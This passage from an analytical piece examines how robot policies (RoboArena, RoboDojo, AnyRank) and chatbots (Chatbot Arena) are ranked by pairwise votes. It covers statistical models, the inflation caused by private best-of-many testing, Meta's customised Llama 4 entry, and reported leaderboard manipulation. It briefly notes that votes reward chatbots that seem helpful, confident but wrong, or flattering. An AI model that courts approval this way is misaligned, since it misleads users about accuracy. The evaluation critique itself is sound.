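P(A beats B) = Σ νt × σ(θA + ψA,t − τt) × (1 − σ(θB + ψB,t − τt)).

The sum runs over the groups t, and σ(z) is again 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The share of comparisons in group t is νt, and the difficulty of its tasks is τt. A's overall ability is θA, and ψA,t is how much better or worse A does on group t than on the others. The first σ is the chance that A solves the task, and the last factor is the chance that B fails.

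Suppose A's ability is 1, B's is 0, and neither has any special strengths. On a task of difficulty 0, A alone succeeds 37% of the time and B alone 13%. On a very easy task, with a difficulty of −4, A alone succeeds 1.8% of the time and B alone 0.7%. The two policies seldom get different results on the easy task, but on either task, when only one succeeds, it is A 73% of the time. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't change which policy is ahead in this model. Only the ψ terms can do that, by making B better on some groups.

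The program receives only the names of the two policies and the verdict, with no information about the task. It therefore can't distinguish between two comparisons of the same pair with the same verdict, even if one involved a drawer and the other a towel. Seven policies form 21 pairs, and the wins, losses and ties for each pair give two independent proportions. The data thus provide 42 proportions to fit a model with almost 550 parameters. Penalties on large parameter values still let the program produce an answer, but the groups it finds can't be assumed to match real types of task. An optional version also uses the progress scores, which are specific to each trial.

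### How the ranking compared with a conventional test

Evaluators at seven universities made 612 comparisons. After each one, they ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, which brought the total to 4,284 rollouts. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress score over all these rollouts and call this reference ranking the "oracle".

The conventional test used 17 fixed tasks from an earlier paper, with 44 attempts per policy. RoboArena used correlation and "mean maximum rank violation" to measure how closely each ranking matched the reference. For each policy, the second measure takes the largest performance gap between it and any other policy ranked on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps across policies. Swapping two nearly equal policies therefore raises this measure only slightly.

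RoboArena's ranking was closer to the reference than the conventional ranking was on these measures. The model that includes task difficulty did better than either Elo or the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. About 100 comparisons, or 200 rollouts, produced a good ranking, while the conventional test needs 308 rollouts for seven policies.

The reference gives RoboArena an advantage, though, because the reference comes from the same scenes, tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, and 29% of its rollouts are the compared attempts. The conventional test used other tasks in other scenes. The result is good evidence that 17 tasks are a poor sample of what people at seven universities would ask a robot to do. It is much weaker evidence for pairwise verdicts or the new rating model, because averaging the progress scores from the paired trials also came close to the reference.

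The verdicts do add some information, since they differed from the progress scores in 11% of comparisons. In these cases the evaluator either preferred one of two policies with equal scores or preferred the policy with the lower score. In one trial both policies completed the task, but one had dropped a computer mouse too early and had to pick it up again.

Atreya and colleagues also had language models sort the tasks into categories and summarise the evaluators' comments on each policy. The models' categories matched a human expert's about 95% of the time. The policies were fairly reliable at picking up, pushing and placing objects, but often failed with tools, cloth and instructions with several steps. π0-FAST-DROID was the best of the seven policies.

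### Fixed tasks or varied scenes

RoboArena standardises how policies are compared and lets the scene vary, whereas most robot benchmarks standardise the scene. *RoboDojo* (2026), for example, uses real robots and has operators reset each scene by a set procedure. It also has expert human operators with over 1,500 hours of practice attempt the same tasks by remote control.

| | Conventional test | RoboArena, 2025 | RoboDojo, July 2026 |
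|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Tasks | 17, fixed | Hundreds, chosen by evaluators | 18, fixed |
| Attempts per policy | 44 | About 175 in the paired trials | 180 |
| Main result | Average performance | Rating from comparisons | Success rate and score |

One argument for fixed tasks is that they help developers find out why a policy fails. To learn whether a new camera angle is the cause, developers have to change only the angle. Atreya and colleagues concede that RoboArena's trials differ in too many ways for this, and they recommend running smaller, controlled tests alongside its trials.

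Fixed tasks also give each policy a result that doesn't depend on the other entrants. Comparing its success rate with a human operator's indicates whether the robot is good enough to use. The top policy on RoboArena may still fail most tasks if the others fail more often.

Atreya and colleagues reply that a fixed test is too narrow to measure a general policy, and that laboratories can't reproduce it exactly. *Manipulation Benchmark Audit* supports the first point. On LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, a small model that couldn't read the instructions scored at or near the best published result. The audit also found that only 19.8% of claims of a new best result on LIBERO were provably statistically significant.

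The choice of tasks can even determine which model ranks first. *RoboDojo* includes 42 simulated tasks as well as the 18 real ones, and OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated ranking. According to Understanding Robots, it did very well on tasks that require some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first.

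No single group chooses all the tasks in RoboArena, but the ranking still depends on which tasks the evaluators choose. If most of them test picking and placing, the ratings mainly measure that skill. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that evaluators can move on to harder tasks as policies improve. But the rating program pools old and new comparisons, so a policy tested mostly on the easier tasks of 2025 may get a rating that doesn't reflect how well it does on newer ones.

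The biggest loss is exact repetition, because once an evaluator has cleared the table, nobody can run the same trial with another policy. A new BASALT agent can be compared with stored videos from the same seeds, but a new robot policy has to be run against older policies in a new scene, so someone has to keep those policies running. If a company switches off the server for an unreleased model, later policies can be compared with it only indirectly, through other policies that were tested against both.

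The stored trials can still be used to recalculate the ranking. Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a data vendor's listing, describes a public, MIT-licensed release of the rollouts, scores and preferences up to 3 February 2026.

In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) used RoboArena data to test a different ranking method. They object that a Bradley–Terry fit usually puts every policy in a definite order, even when there are too few trials to support it. Their method limits the probability that even one pair is in the wrong order, and leaves a pair unranked if the evidence is too weak.

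This is demanding because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of policies. Fifteen policies form 105 pairs, so dividing a 5% risk of error equally would allow each pair only about 0.05%. AnyRank instead transfers a pair's share of the risk to the remaining pairs once it has settled that pair, which makes the others easier to settle. It also uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next. In the researchers' experiments, it needed up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other methods with a statistical guarantee.

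AnyRank's guarantee assumes that tasks are drawn independently at random from one distribution. RoboArena's evaluators choose their own tasks, and one evaluator may spend a whole afternoon testing policies on opening drawers. The guarantee therefore covers ranking errors due to chance, but not those due to an unbalanced choice of tasks.

### RoboArena in 2026

New policies overtook the original seven. The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* reports that Spirit v1.6, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led in June 2026 with 1,924 points, followed by two Nvidia policies, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy with 1,881 and DreamZero with 1,763. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a 43-point lead means Spirit would win 56% of its comparisons with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. The leaderboard also marked Spirit's rating as based on few trials, so its lead was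 weak evidence that it was the better policy.

The same month, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, one of the benchmark's maintainers reported some evidence of manipulation (Pertsch, 2026). Pertsch wrote that members of the robotics community had flagged part of this evidence and that the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay from that month, adds that some teams that had volunteered to test policies often didn't complete all their assigned evaluations.

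Teams have a reason to volunteer, because each comparison they run earns them a comparison of their own policy. A team could bias the ranking by abandoning trials selectively, whereas abandoning them at random would only waste effort. Suppose a policy truly wins half its comparisons, but its own team recognises it and abandons half of the trials it is losing. The policy would then appear to win 67%, which adds about 120 points on the chess scale, nearly three times Spirit's lead. Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had not tested how well the system would withstand dishonest evaluators.

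RoboArena also covers only one type of robot, the Franka arm. Understanding Robots notes that hardly anyone has independently tested the leading American companies' models. RoboArena allows companies to enter a policy without handing it over, so secrecy alone doesn't explain the lack of testing. Some of these companies build their own robots, and a policy for a humanoid can't simply control a Franka arm.

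### Rival evaluations

Several alternatives to RoboArena use simulation so that trials can be repeated exactly. *RoboLab* (2026) has 120 tasks for policies trained on DROID, and researchers can change the wording of an instruction or the surroundings while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can also run many more attempts in simulation. According to NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, going from 70 attempts to 1,030 narrows the 95% interval around a 90% success rate from about 15 percentage points to 4.

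NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's. *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also found broad agreement, although two policies in the middle swapped places. But MESA compared policy designs that the researchers had retrained on simulated data. The versions trained on real DROID recordings succeeded too rarely in the simulator to give a reliable ranking. A laboratory could use MESA to choose a promising design, but would still need a real robot to test the trained policy.

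*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by rebuilding real scenes in simulation and asking people to compare the policies' attempts. Researchers can then change a texture or move an object and repeat the test, and the people judging the results don't need a robot.

The RoboColosseum project plans to do more testing on real robots. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O’Shei, 2026) describes a partnership with the AI platform Hugging Face that offers more than 100 robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to provide 10,000 hours of testing and publish every rollout, including the failures. *RoboColiseum* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, runs in simulation. It lists policies trained on demonstrations separately from agent systems, which generate robot commands as they go and adjust them to the results. RoboDojo now separates the two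 as well.

Language models had become strong competitors by November 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts two of them at the top of an index that combines several robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground offers evaluations to developers, so it has an interest in such rankings. On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the top language model succeeded about one time in ten, and each completed task cost $115. This figure apparently includes failed attempts, so a single attempt would cost about $12. A team that entered such a model in RoboArena would have to pay about $12 for every comparison, more than twice what a whole comparison cost in BASALT.

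## Chatbot Arena and the weaknesses of a public leaderboard

The laboratories behind RoboArena share a set of demonstrations as well as a way of comparing policies. Chatbot Arena shares only the comparison part of the workflow: people's votes, the code that turns them into ratings, and the leaderboard. The chatbots it ranks have no common training data or method, and many of their developers keep both secret.

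### What the site publishes

A visitor compares two anonymous chatbots' answers to the same prompt, then picks the better one, calls a tie or says both are bad. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

The site began as a PhD research project at Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. In February 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 5 million votes. *Arena owns model feedback loop*, from the investor-research site Sacra, gives a total of 82 million by June. The two figures probably count different things, since the increase would require about 19 million new votes a month.

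Outsiders can download part of this data. Bakshi and colleagues used three public releases:

- 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024, without the prompts or answers
- 106,134 votes from June to August 2024, with the answers
- 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with the answers

The wording of the release policy has become more cautious. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena said that the site releases "data collected from the platform". In the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promises only "a fraction" of it. Both versions say that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data.

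The rating code is open source, and a few lines of code with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* can build a leaderboard from the 2025 votes. But that leaderboard covers the 53 models in that release, not the current ones. The site also publishes its finished scores as a dataset, which can fall behind the site. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user reported that a model in the site's top 10 was missing from the dataset, and a maintainer then updated the dataset by hand.

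### What a high rating can't explain

One company's chatbot may rank above another's because it has a larger network, more training text, better human feedback or a different training method. The system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, could also be the reason, because Arena lets developers choose it. AlpacaFarm avoids this ambiguity by giving every method the same starting model and data.

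Some pairs of models on Chatbot Arena come closer to an experiment. Bakshi and colleagues report that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters beat the 8-billion version in 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them. Both are Meta models of the same generation, so size probably explains the difference, though Meta may also have trained them differently.

The votes also measure only what visitors can notice and care about. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that such votes reward seeming helpful much more than factual correctness, honesty and safety. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may well prefer an answer that is confident but wrong.

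The ranking also cannot show whether the leading chatbot is good enough. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the average chatbot on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against the average one of May 2023. Yet visitors called both answers bad in 20.6% of votes, about as often as before (19.4%).

### From votes to ratings

The site first used Elo ratings but switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) recounts. The program counts a tie as half a win for each chatbot and converts the results to a chess-like scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

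The site has used a method called the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in its ratings. A program draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so that some votes appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the ratings again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a chatbot's ratings form its confidence interval.

Since November 2025, Arena has also published a "rank spread" for each chatbot, the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. Suppose three chatbots have ratings of 1,500 ± 5, 1,497 ± 8 and 1,480 ± 6. The first two intervals overlap, so either chatbot could be first or second. The third chatbot's interval ends at 1,486, below both of the others, so it can only be third.

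These intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected, not for bias in who votes, what visitors ask or which versions developers choose to publish.

New and leading chatbots appear in more battles, which could distort the ranking if the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. Arena's operators therefore reweight the votes and say the scores stay unbiased however they choose the pairs. Reweighting can correct for pairs that meet too often or too rarely, but not for pairs that never meet.

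Another adjustment, called style control, deals with chatbots that win votes through long or heavily formatted answers. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(sA − sB + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …).

Each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature of length or formatting, such as the number of headings. Each g is the effect of that feature on votes, which the program estimates together with the ratings. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a gap of 0.41, or 70 points. If A's longer answers account for 0.20 of this, the style-controlled gap is 0.21, or about 36 points, and A would win 55% of the votes if both wrote in the same style.

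Like AlpacaEval's length correction, this one can remove credit for useful detail. It doesn't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as flattery.

### Private testing and the best of ten

Developers can test an unreleased chatbot on the site under a code name. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous chatbots who their developers were. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a chatbot may misidentify its developer. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

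Singh and colleagues argue that an unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many variants and publish only the best score. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for. It says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, but acknowledges that large laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

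Reporting only the best of several scores inflates the result, as with robomimic's checkpoints, even if every developer is allowed to do it. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top variant will be rated about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, the average excess is about 20 points. A 15-point lead means winning only 52% of votes, but it can move a model past several close rivals.

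Singh and colleagues simulated this gain and estimated it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of their simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports the 11-point figure. If 35% of votes are ties and the opponents are evenly matched, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 5 points. The highest score among 50 variants is then too high by 2.25 standard errors on average, or 11.5 points. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points by luck, the standard error would have to be 65 points, which means fewer than 20 votes per variant.

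A gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come mostly from real differences between the variants. LMArena approves of testing that helps a company find its best model. But a company that tests 27 versions on the site's visitors has an advantage over one that has to guess which version they will like, so the companies' ranks aren't a fair comparison of their training methods.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical models with standard errors of about 11 points would differ by 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise, so the reply doesn't answer the criticism.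 Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so at least some of that difference is probably real.

LMArena's better argument is that new votes after the release remove the bias. Suppose each of ten variants has 1,000 votes, and the winner's rating is about 14 points too high as a result. Adding 2,000 new votes to the winner's first 1,000 would cut the bias to a third, or less than 5 points. Counting only the new votes would remove it completely.

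### Llama 4 and training for the leaderboard

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard from the one it released for download. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the customized model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. Until then, a developer who picked Llama 4 for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one ranked.

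A company can also adapt a model by training it on conversations from the site. To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues trained a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters three times, with the same number of training steps but different shares of Arena data. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

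| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data helps specifically with Arena-style prompts. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a simulated judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes on the site.

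The objection is fair about the size of the gain. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* lists rankings from simulated judges that put only about 71% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the Arena ranking. Some gain with human voters is still likely, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The experiment also can't separate the effect of familiar prompts from the effect of the Arena data's answers, some of which may have been better than those in Cohere's own data.

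Developers don't have equal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models whose trained parameters are public, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. The two sides differ mainly over whether a model like Llama counts as open source, since 29.7% and 8.9% add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

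One cause is how often the site shows each model. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Private variants also bring in data, since each one has its own conversations with visitors.

### Models that leave the site

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had practically stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Retired models keep their old votes, but visitors' questions change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a chatbot that is good at Russian left the site in 2023, its rating hardly reflects this strength.

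The researchers simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind and the next 1,000 mostly of the second. When D left after the first half, the final order changed, and D ranked lower than if it had stayed. The win rates were extreme, so the simulation shows that retiring a model can change a ranking, but not how much retirements have changed the real leaderboard. LMArena promised to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

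### When two votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* tests how many votes must be removed to change the top-ranked model. A program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits all the ratings to check the result.

| Set of human votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
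|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 unexpectedly lost, to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these two votes moved that version past another version of GPT-4 into first place. The program searches for the worst case, so removing two votes at random would almost never change which chatbot came first. The paper also cites earlier research in which dishonest votes changed the top of the ranking.

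MT-bench, the smallest set in the table, is the most robust. The paper suggests that expert judges and carefully written questions are the reason. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also attributes this to the set's smaller size. But a small set doesn't make a ranking more trustworthy, and the percentages are misleading here.

Suppose a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents, without ties. Removing one defeat raises its rating by about 2/n on the Bradley–Terry scale, and the rating's standard error is 2/√n. Removing √n defeats therefore raises the rating by one standard error. With 10,000 votes this takes 100 removals, or 1%, and with 100 votes it takes 10, or 10%. A small set of votes can therefore withstand the loss of a larger share only because its ratings are less certain.

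The average model in the Chatbot Arena set had about 1,800 votes, so erasing a lead of one standard error would require removing about 42 votes. A lead that disappears after two votes are removed is practically a tie, so rank is a poor basis for choosing between two such models.

In a smaller set of comparisons, each vote and each judge matters more. A BASALT agent has about 359 comparisons, so 19 of them amount to one standard error. The busiest judge supplied about 36 per agent, assuming an even spread. If that judge consistently favoured one style of play, their judgements alone could decide the order of two agents with close scores. Anyone publishing a small ranking should therefore recalculate it without each judge in turn, as well as without the most influential votes.

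### Reforms by October 2026

Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for in 2025:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena shares them only with the developer |
| Limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
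| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Yes |

If a developer tested a model privately, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes" after its release. In 2025, LMArena planned to do this only if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, but it specified 2,000 new votes, a number the current policy leaves out. A developer who wants a score before the release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4, but developers can still test many variants and release the one that visitors liked best.

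Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, and Arena shares those conversations with the developer to help improve the model. Singh and colleagues found that the public datasets leave out private battles. If these battles affect the ratings of public models, outsiders can't fully check the leaderboard with the published votes and code.

Arena also sells evaluation services, according to Sacra, which gives it a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. This makes independent checks more important, although it doesn't show that the ranking favours any company.

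In July 2026, Arena added AutoEval scores, which don't require new votes, because real votes take time to collect. Arena's *Product Changelog* describes the scores as the output of reward models based on millions of users' preferences. A new chatbot can get a score immediately, but the reward models learned from votes on older chatbots. Over-optimisation, as in AlpacaFarm, is also a risk, because developers with large amounts of Arena data could train a similar reward model and fit their chatbots to it.
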